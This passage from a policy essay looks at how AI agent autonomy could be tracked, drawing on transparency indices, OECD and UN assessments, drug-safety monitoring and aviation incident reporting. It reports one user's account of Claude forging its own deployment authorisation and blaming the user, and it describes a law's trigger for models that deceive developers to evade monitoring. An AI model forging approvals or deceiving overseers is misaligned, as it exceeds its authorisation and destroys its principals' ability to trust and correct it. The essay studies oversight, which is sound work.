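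A university or established nonprofit could employ the team, store the archive and replace people who leave, but it couldn't guarantee a regular schedule. The transparency index describes itself as annual, but its second edition came seven months after the first and its third 19 months after that. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December, but it isn't late yet, because the 2025 edition came out on 9 December.

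### Who should pay

Governments can afford a small index for decades, and some can legally require companies to answer questions. But ministers can change an institute's mandate, and they may not welcome a finding that their policy has failed. A fixed-term grant to a university, with a written right to publish, would protect the index's team better than a place in a government department.

Philanthropic funders usually have less to lose from a bad grade than the companies do, but they may have strong views about AI. The Future of Life Institute runs its index and also recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse changes to their commitments to pause development. An outside panel limits the institute's control over the grades, but the institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence. A reader who opposes the policies it recommends has some reason to check those choices.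 Donors can also change priorities quickly, which is dangerous for an index that becomes useful only after several editions.

Direct payments from the companies under review are the worst funding option, because a team that needs its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Smaller ties matter too. The transparency team graded Anthropic with the help of an agent that ran on Anthropic's model. The final scores depended on human review, so any effect was probably small, but a team could easily run a second agent on a competitor's model. Wan and colleagues disclose their past jobs and business interests in AI companies, so readers can at least judge the conflicts themselves.

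Industry money would be safer if a law required every large developer to pay a fixed share of its revenue into a fund that someone else managed. No company could then punish the index by withdrawing its money. Without such a law, I would prefer a five-year grant from several foundations or governments, with none providing more than half. Part of the grant should pay for a handover year in which the outgoing annotators and their successors score the same companies. New annotators can shift the average score, just as new rules can.

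## Intergovernmental assessments of AI agents

Intergovernmental assessments of AI mostly summarise other people's measurements, so their findings about agents depend on how good those measurements are and how carefully the writers use them. This limits how well an intergovernmental body could maintain a long-running measure of autonomy, even though governments already sponsor such assessments regularly.

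### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026.

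A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Subject experts comment on early drafts. Representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then review a full draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments don't negotiate the text.

The reference list lets a reader trace what the report claims about agents.

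| Claim | Source | What the source measured |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are increasingly common across industries | The first AI Agent Index, a McKinsey report and a survey for IBM | 67 systems at the end of 2024, and what companies and developers reported |
| More agents have entered real-world use since January 2025 | The first AI Agent Index | Releases of the same 67 systems |
| The time over which agents can operate autonomously has doubled every seven months | METR | How long people need for tasks that models can complete |

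The claim about growth since January 2025 is almost certainly true, but the supporting chart comes from a survey made in December 2024, before that period began. The second edition of the index would have been better evidence, but it came out in February 2026, too late for a report that covers evidence published before December 2025.

Bengio and colleagues misdescribe METR's time horizons as "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate", although METR warns that they do not measure this. Elsewhere in the report, they correctly describe the same trend as growth in the complexity of software tasks that agents can complete. The error remained in a report to which more than 100 experts contributed, and it could easily lead a policymaker to think that METR had measured autonomy.

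Developers supply much of the remaining evidence. An asterisk in the reference list marks any source that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. A table of AI systems gives seven examples of agents, and all nine references for them have an asterisk. The reference for Claude Code is Anthropic's report on two of its models, not on the product. Citing developers is a reasonable way to show that an agent exists, but it doesn't show how people supervise it.

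The academic evidence isn't entirely separate from the report either. Stephen Casper, first author of the first AI Agent Index, belongs to the writing group, as does Rishi Bommasani of the transparency index. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but the report doesn't independently confirm a finding from the AI Agent Index by repeating it.

The report's cut-off date also excluded the most direct evidence on exercised autonomy, the studies by Anthropic, Stein and OpenAI, which all appeared in 2026. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how developers build and deploy advanced systems, especially those that companies use internally.

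### The OECD's incident monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs its own data series, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches the news daily for harm involving AI. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm.

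Suppose the online shop's complaints agent refunds 3,000 customers twice over a weekend, and several newspapers report it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the event would pass through these steps.

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring service, groups the articles into one event and tags it as related to AI.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
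3. The models then classify each article separately. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if the summary suggested an incident.
4. Another model reads three articles from prominent outlets and writes a title and summary. It also records details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity.
5. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the database, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

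If no newspaper had reported the refunds, the monitor would have recorded nothing. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a report published a week later on the shop's losses would probably count as a second incident. The number of incidents is also unclear, because the OECD's description gives the daily average of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The monitor does well on continuity. When the OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024, it began relabelling earlier events with the new one. The OECD will need to do this again whenever it changes models.

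But even a consistent count of incidents can't show how much autonomy people give agents. Suppose agents complete a million unsupervised tasks and cause 10 reported incidents one year, then complete four million and cause 20 the next. Reported incidents per task have halved, but the monitor would show only that incidents doubled. Reported incidents could also double with no change in use, if journalists became twice as interested in agents.

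The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids part of this problem by comparing how media attention shifts among 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety. This is a sensible use of news data, but a theme's share of coverage can fall just because another theme attracts more. A tracker could use the monitor to find cases worth investigating, then ask the companies involved whether anyone had approved the agent's actions.

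### Definitions, surveys and company reports

The OECD has also tried to settle the terminology. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which it published in February 2026, compares existing definitions of agents. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper includes four levels of "action autonomy".

| Level | Who decides whether to act | In the example |
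|---|---|---|
| None | Only the human can act | A chatbot suggests a repair and the programmer types it in |
| Low | The system acts if a human approves | Claude Code in Manual mode asks before each edit |
| Medium | The system acts unless a human stops it | The programmer watches in auto mode |
| High | The system acts without human involvement | A timer starts the agent at night, with nobody present |

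This scale measures only approval, whereas Feng and colleagues' five levels combine approval with planning. It therefore suits coding agents better and would be easier to turn into survey questions or log entries. However, the line between medium and high depends on what users do. A programmer who turns on auto mode and walks away can't stop the agent, so a tracker would need to know whether anyone was watching.

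The paper does not measure how agents are distributed across these levels, and its figures on uptake come from other sources. In a survey of more than 49,000 people by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, about half of the respondents used agents or planned to. The other main figure, from the company SuperAGI, is a 920% rise in GitHub projects using agent frameworks between early 2023 and mid-2025. Two of the frameworks it names, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, appeared only in spring 2023, so the count started from almost nothing. Both figures describe adoption and do not distinguish programmers who approve every edit from those who let agents make edits without approval.

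According to a summary, the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* calls for more data on how different sectors use agents. It proposes indicators including job advertisements, investment, research output and reported incidents. Countries could collect this data regularly, but it wouldn't show how closely people supervise agents. NICT's follow-up, the *Agentic AI Project*, is studying use cases, which may explain how organisations supervise agents but won't show how this changes over time.

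A survey is the OECD's most realistic way to measure autonomy repeatedly. The OECD already surveys employers and workers about AI, most recently in 2026. In each round, it could ask both groups which of the four levels applies to their agents' most common tasks. The answers would cover firms whose records no developer can see. Because they would be self-reported, they could overstate how closely staff check their agents' work.

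The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD publishes companies' voluntary written answers about how they manage risk, security and transparency. Its *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists a July 2026 post on how the software company Salesforce sees the framework reducing fragmentation in AI governance.

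Written descriptions of a company's practices can't be averaged or plotted. The framework could measure autonomy if every participating company reported the same numbers each year, such as the share of sessions at each of the four levels. Because participation is voluntary, it would also need separate results for the companies that reported every year.

### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations has the broadest membership of any of these bodies. Its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025 and, in February 2026, appointed the 40 members the Secretary-General had proposed. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. According to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the members serve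 until February 2029 and will report every year. UN News (2026) explains that they come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and have a scientific rather than regulatory role.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, is the panel's first assessment. One of its eight sections on the main evidence is about agents. The panel concludes that institutions built to oversee software with a human in the loop don't fit systems that act by themselves. It also warns that adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve results.

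The figures in that section include scores on research tasks, the share of developers' new code that AI writes and the success rate of attacks on coding agents. None of them measures how often people approve, refuse or stop an agent's actions. The panel notes that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement, and that AI producers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy.

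The panel's findings also overlap with those of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who chairs that report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both reports use METR's time horizons, so a government that finds the same trend in both is relying on a single set of measurements.

The OECD generally uses "agentic AI" to mean several agents working together, while the United Nations panel applies the term to any system that acts with increasing autonomy. A single agent that browses the web would count under the panel's usage but not usually under the OECD's. Two surveys using these different definitions could therefore report very different levels of adoption in the same country.

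### The comparison with climate science

The UN panel aims to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is for global warming, according to SpaceDaily. Neither panel collects its own measurements. The IPCC assesses research that draws on records from national weather agencies, which follow common standards for placing instruments and taking readings, so temperatures can be compared across countries and years. The UN panel has no similar records of how autonomously AI agents work, because no agency has the job of measuring this and no standard defines a turn or an approval. Expert review can't turn Anthropic's and OpenAI's different measures into one series.

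### Authority and its limits

Intergovernmental bodies can do some things that a university team can't. A definition that many governments have accepted is more likely to be used in laws, surveys and contracts. Their assessments also reach countries that could never test a leading model themselves. These assessments raise few privacy problems because they mostly draw on published material.

Government involvement also has drawbacks. Officials from 16 countries contributed to the OECD's paper on agents, along with business and civil society representatives. The OECD discussed the paper in November 2025 and published it in February 2026, a reasonable pace for a definition but too slow for tracking products. The UN panel's members need only reach broad consensus, not endorse every point. This is easier than getting governments to agree on a text, but it may still favour cautious wording. The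 panel plans to publish short thematic papers between its annual reports, which would help it keep up with changes such as Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default.

Some of these projects depend heavily on a few sponsors. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The report also uses the AI Security Institute's results in a chart of how well models perform tasks relevant to copying themselves. The writers' control over the content protects them from direct interference, but the British government could still stop paying. The OECD developed its incident monitor with support from a private foundation.

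These bodies could help most by setting a common standard for the records. The OECD seems better placed than the UN to write it, because the United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, contributed to the OECD's paper on agents but voted against the UN panel. China is not an OECD member, so a standard for Chinese agents would need another route, perhaps through the UN panel, which has two Chinese members. Companies would have to apply the standard to their own records, and neither body can make them do so.

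## Drug safety monitoring

Drug regulators have tracked products after release for about sixty years. They rely on reports from people who suspect that a medicine has caused harm, and on records that insurers and hospitals already keep. Anyone tracking AI agents could borrow from both methods.

A medicine can pass its trials and still injure people, because trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms and too short to reveal slow ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including a single case, and doctors might attribute that case to chance. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* that adverse reactions can occur even after extensive and successful trials.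 Tests of AI models before release have a similar limit. They can show what an agent can do, but not whether a programmer will stop reading its permission requests after three months.

### Reports of suspected harm

In spontaneous reporting, a doctor, patient or manufacturer who suspects that a medicine caused harm tells the regulator, without having to prove it. According to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, the Netherlands, the UK and Denmark set up the first such systems in the 1960s. The British system is called the Yellow Card scheme. The World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. National centres send their reports to VigiBase, the WHO's global database.

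In the United States, reports about medicines go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has long stored them in a database called FAERS. In March 2026 the FDA launched a replacement that merges seven databases, covering products from vaccines to animal food. The FDA processed about 6 million reports a year in the old databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 per report. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

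The FDA codes each event with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so "threw up" and "vomiting" count as the same reaction. AI has no such dictionary in general use. One user may write that an agent "went rogue" and another that it "deployed without asking", and an analyst has to decide whether both reports describe the same behavior.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts search these databases for medicines whose reports mention a particular harm unusually often. A standard test is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which the UK regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. Suppose a similar database for AI agents held these reports.

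| | Action without approval | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | a = 50 | b = 950 | 1,000 |
| All other agents | c = 200 | d = 19,800 | 20,000 |

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (50/1,000) / (200/20,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

The share of reports that describe action without approval is therefore five times as high for this agent as for the others. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and two statistical checks indicate that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. This example easily meets those criteria, since the agent would have only 10 such reports if its share were the same as the others'.

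A signal is a reason to investigate. An investigator would read the 50 reports, ask the developer for logs and check whether the users had turned on auto-approve without realising it. The PRR does not show how often the agent acts without approval, because nobody knows whether 10,000 people used the agent or 10 million.

The ratio can also change even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the developer fixed a crash that caused 500 of the other complaints, the 50 reports would make up 10% of the total and the PRR would rise to 10. Publicity alone can create a signal. If 40 of the 50 users reported only because they had read a news story about the agent, the PRR would have been about 1 without that story.

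Most harm from drugs is never reported to a regulator. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies in 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If events involving the invented agent went unreported at these rates, 50 reports would represent between about 280 and 2,500 events. Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of which were reported to the national monitoring programme.

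Under-reporting has little effect on the PRR if it affects every product and complaint equally, because the missing reports cancel out. A simple count, however, can rise just because people report a larger share of events. Buabeng and colleagues note that reports in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, an increase surely too large to be explained by more dangerous medicines alone.

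A more basic weakness of the PRR for tracking autonomy is that it compares products with one another. If every agent began to act without approval more often, and the shares in the example doubled to 10% and 2%, the PRR would still be 5.

Manufacturers' own reports need checking too. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of reactions they reported. An AI developer could similarly record an unwanted deletion as a user's mistake with the settings.

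### Queries that return only totals

To calculate a rate, a regulator needs to know how many people took the medicine, including those who had no problems. Health insurers know this because they pay for the prescriptions. The FDA's Sentinel System draws on insurers' and healthcare organisations' records without gathering them in one place. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* and *Principles & Policies* describe the process.

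1. Each organisation converts its records to a common format, so that a prescription or diagnosis looks the same everywhere. It removes or masks information that directly identifies patients.
2. A program checks the converted data for gaps and contradictions. Staff at a coordinating centre then compare them with the organisation's previous batch.
3. When the FDA has a question, the centre writes a program to answer it and sends the program to the organisations.
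4. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and returns the results, usually as totals.
5. The centre combines the results and passes them to the FDA, usually without naming the organisations.

Some questions require records about individual patients, which the organisations send without direct identifiers. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* gives a total of 500.1 million patient identifiers in the network for 2000 to 2024. That is more than the US population, probably in part because someone who changes insurer can get a second identifier.

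Pooling data this way lets the FDA study harms too rare for any one insurer to detect, but a careful study can take years. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* used records from four national insurers and one state's public insurance programme. The researchers analysed the data between December 2022 and August 2023, and the paper appeared in 2026. A study of coding agents with that delay would describe products that had since changed substantially. Simple counts run with a ready-made program should be much faster.

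### A similar query for AI agents

A regulator might want to know in what share of last month's coding sessions an agent made at least ten tool calls in a row without a person's approval. The participating companies would first have to agree on what counts as a session and what counts as an approval. Each company would then keep a table with one row per tool call, showing a random session number, the time, the product, the permission setting, whether a person or a program started the session, and whether a person, a classifier or nobody approved the call. The table would not need to include prompts or code.

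The coordinating centre would send the same program to each company, and the results might look like this.

| Participant | Sessions | Sessions with ten unapproved calls in a row | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2,000,000 | 600,000 | 30% |
| Developer B | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Cloud company C | 500,000 | 250,000 | 50% |
| All | 3,500,000 | 950,000 | 27% |

The companies would have to return counts as well as percentages, because a simple average of the three percentages would give 30%. They would also need a rule against double counting. If developer A runs its model for some of the cloud company's customers, both might report the same sessions, so only the company that runs the model should count them.

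Much of the information would be missing at first, because API customers handle approvals in their own software. The network would therefore need to include some of the businesses that deploy agents, or the makers of their agent software. For customers with zero data retention, the software would have to fill in the table during the session.

Totals can leak information too. If only Anthropic and OpenAI took part, each could subtract its own count from the published total to learn its rival's. Two harmless-looking queries can also expose one customer. If a region has only one hospital, and one query covers all customers there while another leaves out hospitals, the difference shows how that hospital uses its agents. The centre would have to check each new query against earlier ones and sometimes refuse it.

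The biggest difference from Sentinel is who holds the data. Insurers don't make the drugs they pay for, so they have little reason to hide side effects. AI developers would be reporting on their own products, and cloud companies sell the models whose use they would be counting. Comparing each batch with the last would catch a sudden change but not a company that had miscounted from the start. An outside evaluator, such as METR, could guard against this by watching the program run and checking a sample of sessions.

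Someone would also have to decide who may submit questions to an AI monitoring network. According to the Sentinel Initiative, Sentinel has no arrangement for independent researchers to propose collaborations, but universities, nonprofits and companies can submit questions through a separate programme. If only a government and the developers could use the AI network, outsiders would have less access than they do through that programme.

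### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Existing AI reporting laws resemble the duties on drug manufacturers more than they resemble Sentinel. The main ones are the EU AI Act's *Article 73* and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53.

| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
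| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Four types of critical safety incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

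The European duty has had little practical effect so far. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it seems to have nothing to apply to until those sections take effect, because they define which systems are high-risk. Even then, an ordinary coding agent or the shop's complaints agent would probably fall outside the definition.

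Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Your AI Reference notes that the obligations on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The reporting duty could cover an incident involving Claude Code or Codex, but only if the incident led to serious harm.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Three of its four triggers require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic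 risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The law mentions autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but only if that conduct is a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a person did it. A year of lawful, unsupervised work by an agent would not meet that definition.

Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. They can't read what others have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the state will produce a report on incidents (CalMatters, 2025). Until then, outsiders have no official count of the reports California has received.

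### Public collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and, like the OECD's monitor, relies heavily on news stories. Its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Entry 1,697 concerned a police officer who used a licence-plate tracking system to follow a woman he was seeing. The database includes serious abuses like this one that people commit, so a rise in its total may have nothing to do with agents.

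The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looks for incidents that never reach the news. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, and a cheap model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had acted against people's intentions or concealed something. After removing duplicates, the team had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

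About three-quarters of these incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter model would have produced a much lower total. On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with two experts' joint verdict at least as closely as the experts agreed with each other. But the team chose Claude because it did best of nine models on those same posts, so this result probably overstates its performance somewhat.

A user reported that Claude wrote itself a message authorising the deployment of a website, deployed the site, and then claimed that the message came from the user. A tracker that counts approvals should therefore take its record of them from the product's software, never from the model's account of what happened.

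Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The PRR calculation can be used here to compare months instead of medicines. Incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.60% of screened posts, a ratio of about 2.9. That is above the usual threshold of 2 for a drug, so the increase deserves investigation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be the models' behaviour, wider use of agents or a change in what people report. Wider use could explain much of the increase, given how quickly Codex alone was gaining users.

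The collection has since become a continuing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). News coverage of these figures may prompt more people to post about such cases, just as coverage of a drug's side effects prompts more reports of them.

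The companies know of far more cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. These may include minor events and internal tests, so dividing one number by the other would not give a rate of under-reporting. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, which would at least let outsiders compare counts of similar events.

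### Growth in autonomy without an incident

An agent can gain much more autonomy without triggering any of these systems. Suppose the online shop lets its complaints agent refund up to £20 without approval in January, £50 in April and £200 in July, then removes the limit in October, so that nobody checks what the agent spends. If every refund is correct, the shop has nothing to report under either law, journalists have no story, and no employee posts a screenshot.

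Spontaneous reporting has the same limitation in medicine. If doctors start prescribing a drug at higher doses and no patients fall ill, nobody sends in a Yellow Card. The change appears only in prescription records, which are kept whether or not anything goes wrong. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be routine counts of sessions and approvals, which no public authority seems to collect.

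## Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation safety depends partly on records of flights where nobody was hurt. In the United States, pilots and other staff report their own mistakes confidentially, and airlines pool flight recorder data from ordinary flights. AI seems to have no working equivalent of either, although several groups have proposed a confidential reporting channel.

### Why NASA receives the reports

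On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such details to other airlines.

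The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation were still wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which can't punish pilots, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA funds it, but NASA doesn't let the system's analysts or managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

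### One report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after mishearing a controller. Another radio call had drowned out part of the instruction, so Accascina heard permission to enter controlled airspace when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing happened, but another pilot could easily make the same mistake in busier skies.

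NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle a confidential report. Two analysts read it within five working days and combine it with any other reports of the same event. They select some reports for full analysis and may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address, stamped as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, code the event in standard terms and check the coding. NASA adds the finished record to a public database and destroys the original report.

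If analysts spot a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever could fix it, but they can't order a repair. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so pilots would not mistake the area for one in use.

ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 250 reports. An AI version would need experts with the patience to read many routine reports.

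### What immunity covers

A pilot who reports a violation can avoid a fine or a suspended certificate, though the FAA may still record the violation. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
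- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof. Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential, and NASA forwards them with the reporter's name attached. The FAA may not seek or use any other report for enforcement, but it can act on evidence from elsewhere. If radar had revealed Accascina's mistake, the FAA could have opened a case, and the strip would have helped only with the penalty.

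### Why the counts are not a trend

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month by 2023, but the danger of flying did not increase 22-fold. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, and had almost returned to its 2019 level by 2023.

The FAA warns that people in some parts of aviation are much more willing to report than others, and that nobody verifies most reports. It considers the reports very effective for finding hazards but advises against using them to determine distributions or trends. Counts of drug reports have the same weakness, and counts from a confidential AI channel would too.

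NASA also tried to measure incident rates by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. It asked how many hours they had flown and how many incidents they had seen, the two numbers needed to calculate a rate. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council found the survey's design too flawed to measure rates or trends. An OECD survey on agents could fail in the same way, even with many respondents.

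### Pooling flight-recorder data

Flight recorders don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. In October 2007, four airlines agreed to share their data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. By its fifteenth year, ASIAS had 46 airlines, which carried out over 99% of US airline operations, according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

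MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research centre for the FAA, combines the data that airlines submit to ASIAS. Each airline still owns its data, and no other participant can open it. Rival airlines and the FAA see only aggregates, so an airline can compare itself with the average but not with a named competitor. ASIAS rules also forbid using the information to punish anyone. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a way to encrypt the data on board the aircraft so that analysts can match a flight with airport weather without learning the flight number, the airline or the pilots' names.

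One ASIAS study examined cockpit warnings about high ground that pilots considered wrong or overcautious. By combining several sources of data, the analysts identified why the systems gave warnings when aircraft were in no danger. Pilots who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one. McCollum reports that this and similar studies led to voluntary remedies, such as new airspace procedures, redesigned avionics and extra training. Permission requests in coding agents may create a similar problem, since Claude Code users accept 93% of them. Pooled records could show which requests users almost always approve, whichever company's agent they use.

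Airlines' willingness to share also depends on secrecy. On 28 October 2026, the FAA finalised an order that generally exempts information from freedom of information requests if it was shared voluntarily through the partnership overseeing ASIAS. The exemption does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The FAA may still publish aggregate data, but journalists and academics will find it harder to check.

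### A pattern that nobody acted on

Even good data can go unused. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. According to FlightGlobal, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found data showing 15,214 earlier close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there. The board's chair said the Federal Aviation Administration could have used that data "any time".

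The number of encounters near the airport depends heavily on how an encounter is defined. Price (2026) gave the NTSB these figures in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| What counts as an encounter | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Cockpit collision system tells a pilot to climb or descend | 15 |
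| Within 500 feet | 5.6 |
| Someone files a report of a close call | About 1.5 |

Price found that aviation had no standard definition of a close encounter and that few of the organisations involved knew about the data. The FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. A body that tracks AI agents would therefore need both access to the records and a duty to look for patterns and publish them.

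### How the two systems would work for AI

Suppose the online shop's complaints agent tries to refund £40,000 on a £40 order, and the payment company's limit blocks it. A shop employee could report this in confidence. An analyst would phone the employee to ask whether auto-approve was on and whether anyone was watching. The analyst would then remove the shop's name from the report and alert the maker of the agent software. Engineers at AI developers could also report problems they see in internal use, as could users who see problems on their own computers.

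The host of a confidential reporting system for AI should have expertise in AI, no power to punish and nothing to sell. A government testing institute nearly meets these requirements, but it also tests developers' unreleased models, so a company might worry that a report would affect its next evaluation. A separate unit with its own staff, or a university, would be safer.

Immunity would have to work differently, because software engineers generally have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the law would have to protect them from both. For companies that report promptly, the regulator could waive the fine for a minor, unintended breach. As in aviation, the waiver should exclude crimes and serious accidents, and it should not stop customers from claiming compensation.

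In an AI version of ASIAS, developers would send a trusted third party their session records, including interruptions and any actions that a safeguard blocked, but not prompts or code. Each developer could then see whether its users interrupt agents more or less than average. The third party could investigate new questions without going back to every company, as it would have to with a Sentinel-style query, but a leak would expose more. With only three or four large AI developers, an average would also hide each company's data much less well than it does among 46 airlines.

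### Proposals so far

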